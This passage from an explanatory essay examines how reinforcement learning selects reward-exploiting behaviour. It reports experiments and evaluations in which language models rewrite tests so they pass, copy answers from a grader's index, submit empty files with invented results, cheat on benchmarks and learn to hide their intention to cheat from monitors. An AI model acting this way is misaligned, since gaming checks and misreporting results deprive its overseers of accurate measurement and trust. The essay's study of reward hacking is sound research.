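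In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss occurs because the rule stops training as soon as performance on any goal compatible with the limit might fall. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule may give no protection.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point of a general-purpose system in advance, and conclude that such systems need a principled limit on optimisation. They report no measurements, and Gao and colleagues' successful prediction out to n = 60,000 suggests the decline can be regular enough to extrapolate. But Gao and colleagues could fit their curve only because they had the gold scores, which the designer of a real system lacks.

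A limit on KL divergence is the obvious substitute. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. For the chatbot that began by flattering one user in a thousand, a limit of 5 nats would still allow flattery in almost 80 per cent of replies, and a limit of 1 nat would allow it in 22 per cent. Before training, the designer could sample 10,000 replies from the base policy, which would include about ten flattering ones, but she would have to notice them and realise that they earn more reward.

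## How reinforcement learning selects rules that exploit the reward

Reinforcement learning strengthens even rare flattery if it earns more reward than other responses. The second main objection to the optimistic argument is that, even if no rule in a trained policy compares options by their score, training still favours rules that score well. The policy can therefore end up with the rules that a reward maximiser would have picked for it.

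### Training the satisficer's threshold

In the numerical model, where a reply of warmth u has goal value V = u − u²/6, the satisficer takes the first reply with u above a threshold t. So far the designer has set t. Now suppose that training adjusts it. The chatbot uses a threshold slightly above t for a while, then one slightly below, and the training algorithm moves t towards whichever threshold earned the higher average u.

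An accepted reply has an average u of t + 1, so a higher threshold t always earns more reward, and training keeps raising t. The expected goal value peaks at t = 2 and becomes negative when t exceeds about 4.8.

| Threshold t | Average u (the reward) | Expected V | Replies examined, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.33 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.17 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | −0.17 | 148 |
| 8 | 9 | −4.67 | 2,981 |

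The algorithm doesn't need much data to find which direction raises the reward. If it compares two thresholds 0.1 apart, using 1,000 replies for each, the higher threshold earns more reward about 99 per cent of the time.

At t = 8 the chatbot is still a satisficer. It never compares two replies, and its behaviour is only 8 nats from the base policy's. But its expected goal value is below −2.13, the value for a maximiser that picks from a thousand options. Setting the threshold at its best value, 2, would have helped only briefly, because training would have started to raise it immediately.

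A penalty for examining replies limits how high training raises the threshold. If each reply the chatbot examines reduces its reward by 0.01, the reward is highest at a threshold of ln(1/0.01), or 4.6, where the expected goal value is 0.20. If the penalty is 0.001, training stops at 6.9, where the expected goal value is −2.7. The threshold stops rising when examining more replies would no longer increase the net reward, regardless of where the replies start to do harm. A network that learns to write very warm replies straight away avoids this penalty entirely.

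### An exploit can be a habit

The best-known example of an exploit comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that OpenAI trained an agent on the score, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the agent scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players.

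A policy could behave like this by following a few local habits, such as steering towards the nearest target and holding the turn after hitting it, without comparing the lagoon with the race. Training strengthens turns that lead to points, and enough of these turns make a circle. OpenAI describes only what the boat did, so the network might have computed something more complicated, but the behaviour doesn't require it.

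DeepMind (2020) attributes the problem to reward shaping, in which designers give small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. The rewards for hitting targets changed the best policy from finishing the course to going in circles. Potential-based shaping avoids this by adding reward when the boat advances on some measure of position, such as distance along the course, and subtracting the same amount when it goes back. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a loop back to the starting point yields no net shaping reward.

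Language models do much the same in Çağatan and Zhao's simpler boat race, where GPT-5-mini got stuck on a single arrow tile. The researchers also trained four smaller Qwen models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, on the visible score. Before training, all four did badly on both the visible score and the hidden measure of laps completed. Afterwards, the two largest stepped back and forth, which earned them about 22 visible points but left them near zero on the hidden measure, where about 50 was possible.

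In another game, the agent has to cross an island without falling into the water. It loses a point for every step, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or the water. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, because drowning quickly lost fewer points than wandering. Çağatan and Zhao think the models mistook the water for the goal. Either way, training strengthened a simple rule that scored better than the other behaviors the models had tried.

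In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt measured the problem systematically in four domains, which gives better evidence of how general it is than single examples like the boat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as showing that stronger optimisation can raise the proxy reward while lowering performance on the intended objective.

### How selection undermines premise 3

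Premise 3 of the optimistic argument is that the proxy and the goal correlate at familiar values. The lagoon was familiar to the policy, which must have circled there many times before training ended, but not to OpenAI, which had assumed that points correlate with racing, as they do when people play the game normally. The exploit was therefore in a range that the policy had visited but OpenAI had not checked.

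This will happen often, because reinforcement learning widens the visited range unevenly, towards whatever scores well, including places where the proxy's score is too high. In the numerical model, suppose the designer has checked replies up to u = 3. With a threshold of 2, 37 per cent of the chatbot's replies lie beyond that point, and once training has raised the threshold to 3, all of them do. The chatbot now has more practice with unchecked replies than with any others, so if a policy without search keeps doing what it did before, as Millidge expects, the chatbot will keep giving unchecked replies.

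Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that an evaluator can also give the same score to very different behaviour, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one. Such an exploit doesn't have an extreme proxy value, so a cap on the proxy won't exclude it, just as the satisficer's upper limit wouldn't exclude an artificial sweetener. It can still fit Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of extremal Goodhart, because optimisation has moved the system into an unusual region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds.

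### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small environment for measuring such exploits exactly. The model has to reach a target by combining given numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each once. For example, it can reach 17 from 2, 5 and 7 with 2 × 5 + 7. The model receives one file for its answer and another that tests the answer, and it can edit both. It gets a reward if the test passes. The researchers separately check the answer against the original problem and count a reward hack whenever the test passes but the answer is wrong.

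Eight models were first trained by reinforcement learning alone. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack the reward. The other six improved at the arithmetic, even though the loophole was available throughout.

Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's solutions. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 per cent of these were hacks. They arose because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, not because anyone had planted them. Filtering by the test was itself selection on the proxy, because it removed honest failures and kept every successful hack.

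The researchers used this data to fine-tune the models that had resisted hacking, then trained them with the same reinforcement learning. All of them started with hacking rates near zero, but most learned to hack to some degree. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached 80 to 90 per cent during training, and in the final evaluation Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3 per cent of the time. Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 per cent. Llama3.1-8B stayed close to zero, though it is about as large as the two models that hacked most. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain this, but they didn't test it.

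Some models began hacking the reward when their arithmetic stopped improving, and others replaced correct methods they already had with hacks.

To test whether the resistant models had simply seen too few hacks, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were hacks. All three models started hacking earlier when the set contained more hacks. Llama3.2-3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80 per cent with every set, but the other two ended with a lower rate when only 5 per cent of the solutions were hacks.

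The exploits look a lot like habits, since each model found one trick that worked and used it repeatedly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, almost always rewrote the test so that it reported success. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach and never rewrote the test.

The training also led models to cheat outside the environment where they were trained. Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a standard set, with some tests visible and others hidden. Another language model judged whether each program that passed the visible tests had cheated, for instance by copying the expected answers into the code. Its judgements agreed moderately to substantially with people's. The share judged to be cheating rose from 4 per cent before any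 of this training to 41 per cent after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3 to 38 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward. This suggests that an exploit may not stay in the environment where the policy learned it, though HumanEval is still programming, and the study doesn't show whether the disposition extends to other kinds of work.

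The experiment has other limits. The models were small, each hack took a single obvious edit, and a developer could prevent this particular hack by hiding the tests.

### Comparing models trained in different ways

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four companies on longer tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each model could run commands and read and write files. The tasks had both honest solutions and shortcuts. An automatic classifier searched the records of each run for six kinds of exploit, and a run could count as an exploit even if it was correct.

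In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It listed the files, noticed an index that belonged to the grader, and copied the answers from it in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small statistical model. It read the program that checked submissions, saw that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file along with invented results.

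Looking for an existing index before searching a large log is a sensible habit in most offices. Where models showed their reasoning, they gave an explicit rationale for 72 per cent of exploits, typically that the shortcut was a practical way to save time. Ecological rationality would lead us to expect this kind of failure, because the rule "use a summary if there is one" works well when summaries are part of the job but not when they are the answer key.

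The table gives the exploit rates of seven of the models. The hard versions of the tasks have the same shortcuts as the standard ones, but the honest solution takes more work.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
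| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning straight from the base model. R1-Zero exploited the tasks 13.9 per cent of the time and V3 0.6 per cent, a difference far too large to be chance. The gap was similar in all four families of task.

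The comparison between V3 and R1-Zero doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because other parts of their later training also differ. Thaman acknowledges this and calls the result an association. V3's training examples may have taught it norms of good behavior that R1-Zero never learned, or R1-Zero may persist longer with a task and so find more shortcuts. Within the other companies' model ranges, the models that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also exploited more, but they differ in many other ways too.

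Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning but used no exploits on the standard tasks, so the method does not necessarily produce a model that takes every shortcut. Its exploit rate rose to 1.8 per cent on the hard tasks. That rise is not significant by itself, but none of the 13 models exploited the hard tasks less than the standard ones. Exploits also became much more common in sequences of five or more tasks. Thaman points out that the fifth task in each family is the first whose result the model can't check for itself.

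### When one general rule displaces many local ones

The exploits so far depend on particular situations (a lagoon, an editable test, an index left in a folder). A policy might instead learn a general rule to work out how the grader assigns reward and do whatever earns it. A model that habitually reasons this way across many environments is called a reward-seeker. Turner predicts that standard training won't produce a reward-seeker spontaneously, but a toy model gives conditions under which it would.

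The toy model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds. In a share p of attempts, the AI system reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning, and these attempts earn R on average. In the others, it relies on local skill, meaning whatever it has learned about this kind of task, and they earn L. The expected reward is

pR + (1 − p)L.

Suppose a policy rarely seeks reward at first, but scores higher when it does than when it relies on local skill. Training then makes reward-seeking more common, but it also improves local skill, which gets nearly all of the practice. If local skill comes to score as well as reward-seeking while reward-seeking is still rare, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stays rare.

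Training on more environments can change the outcome, because some lessons transfer between tasks better than others. Asking what the grader checks is useful in almost any environment, whereas skill at repairing one kind of program may be useless elsewhere. If reward-seeking transfers between environments and local skill doesn't, each new environment adds to the growth of p without helping L catch up.

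A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose training in a single environment adds 0.5 to the log odds of reward-seeking before local skill catches up. If reward-seeking transfers perfectly between environments and local skill does not transfer at all, training in N environments adds 0.5N. The table shows the final share of reward-seeking attempts for two starting values.

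| Training environments | Starting at 1 in 1,000 | Starting at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.0002% |
| 10 | 13% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 96% | 2% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 77% |

Reward-seeking takes over fairly suddenly, and making its starting share a thousand times smaller only doubles the number of environments required for it to take over. Fuller simulations, in which the environments varied in difficulty and similarity, produced the same general pattern. Reward-seeking rose with the variety of training, and a lower starting share required more variety.

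This result depends on strong assumptions. Reward-seeking must help on average and transfer at least as well as local skill. The model treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, classifies every attempt as either reward-seeking or local skill, and adds up the transfer from different environments. It also assumes that the two kinds of skill develop separately, which is doubtful. Knowing what a grader rewards is of little use to a system that can't write the program, and one reader argued that if reward-seeking only works by drawing on local skill, training has no reason to select it. Another observed that wide transfer isn't unique to reward-seeking, since arithmetic is useful in many environments too. Existing training runs are probably too complicated to test the model, so its author proposes building small systems in which researchers can measure each quantity.

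If the assumptions hold, the optimistic argument has a problem with premise 1 as well as premise 3. "Find out what earns reward and do it" is a simple rule, but a policy that follows it compares its options by predicted reward, at least some of the time. It would do this even where it had never received reward, whereas the boat's habit is harmless anywhere without a lagoon.

### Cheating by current models

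METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In its standard setup, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

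The cheating made the model's ability very hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which a model fails half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it left those attempts out. METR considers none of these figures reliable. It adds that a task's instructions and wording can affect how much a model cheats. The evaluation shows that exploits are common in a leading model, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning selected them, because it didn't trace the behaviour to any part of the model's training.

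*CheatBench*, from September 2026, compares nine newer systems in ten kinds of work. In a typical task, the system enters a contest in visual skill and has to work out where a photograph was taken. The image data include a reference to a file that contains the coordinates. Noticing the file is harmless, but trying to read it counts as cheating. Phan and colleagues report overall scores from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions often reduced cheating but didn't reliably prevent it. In one case Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next action. Older models such as GPT-5 cheated less on matched tasks.

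Cheating rates vary greatly within a single model. GPT-6 Sol cheated every time in creative writing and professional knowledge work but never in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated every time in knowledge work but only 2 per cent of the time in board games. This looks more like a collection of rules triggered by particular contexts than a general pursuit of reward, which fits the first half of premise 1 and Turner's picture of policies. The comparison is rough because the temptation to cheat also differs between categories.

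Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports even newer results from the security company Gray Swan. In 25 scenarios, the reward-hacking rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Companies that use broadly similar methods thus produce models with very different rates, so current training doesn't inevitably lead to heavy exploitation. However, a low rate may only mean that a model didn't exploit these particular opportunities, as Phan and colleagues warn about their own test.

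### What selection can't do

Optimists can also point out that training can select only behaviour that the policy tries. Suppose the chatbot in the numerical model uses a threshold of 2 in 98 per cent of conversations, 5 in 1.9 per cent and 8 in 0.1 per cent. Each round of training multiplies each threshold's share of conversations by its average reward, then rescales the shares to total 100 per cent.

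| Rounds of training | Threshold 2 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 8 | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 1.30 |
| 5 | 54% | 33% | 13% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1% | 24% | 74% | −3.49 |

If the chatbot never tried a threshold of 8, the proxy would be just as flawed, but the expected goal value after ten rounds would be about −0.1 instead of −3.49. If it tried only a threshold of 2, again with the same proxy, the value would stay at 1.33 however long training lasted.

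This protection is weak when training can reach the exploit in small steps, such as by gradually raising the threshold. It is stronger when the exploit requires behaviour very different from solving the task, such as rewriting the test file. That may be why six of the eight models in Countdown-Code improved at arithmetic under a reward they could easily have faked. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly ever hacked during the later reinforcement learning. It solved about 78 per cent of the problems, more than under any other remedy they tried.

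The same limit applies to good behaviour. In the boat race, Çağatan and Zhao's models never completed a lap during training, so training couldn't strengthen that behaviour. Instructions to explore, a longer memory of past moves and finer-grained feedback didn't help in the games where the researchers tried them. But training could work well where the reward matched the goal. In a game that tests whether an agent still avoids lava after the lava has moved, the trained models did far better than untrained ones.

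Developers can also make the environment harder to exploit. Thaman did this by hiding the grader's files, checking each step, protecting the scoring code and randomising intermediate results. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of runs, averaged over all models, while the success rate barely changed (83.2 against 82.8 per cent), so the models could usually complete the tasks without exploits. These measures are simple, but Thaman says public benchmarks rarely use them, and expects models to find subtler exploits as they improve.

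When a loophole can't be removed, penalizing its use can reduce hacking. Khalifa and colleagues lowered the reward for a detected hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. All three penalties kept hacking below 20 per cent while the model kept improving at the real task, and larger penalties worked better. Telling the model not to touch the tests also reduced hacking, but the stricter of two such instructions reduced its success without hacking to zero.

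A developer can penalise an exploit only after detecting it. In Countdown-Code this is easy, because every hack changes a file, and a program can compare the file with the original. A chatbot that flatters its users leaves no such trace. Penalties also favour exploits that escape detection, because those keep their full reward. Khalifa and colleagues cite work by Bowen Baker and others in which a model under stronger optimisation learned to conceal its intention to cheat while continuing to cheat. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. METR said it could become more concerned about a future model that showed much less of this behaviour, since such a model might have learned to evade detection.
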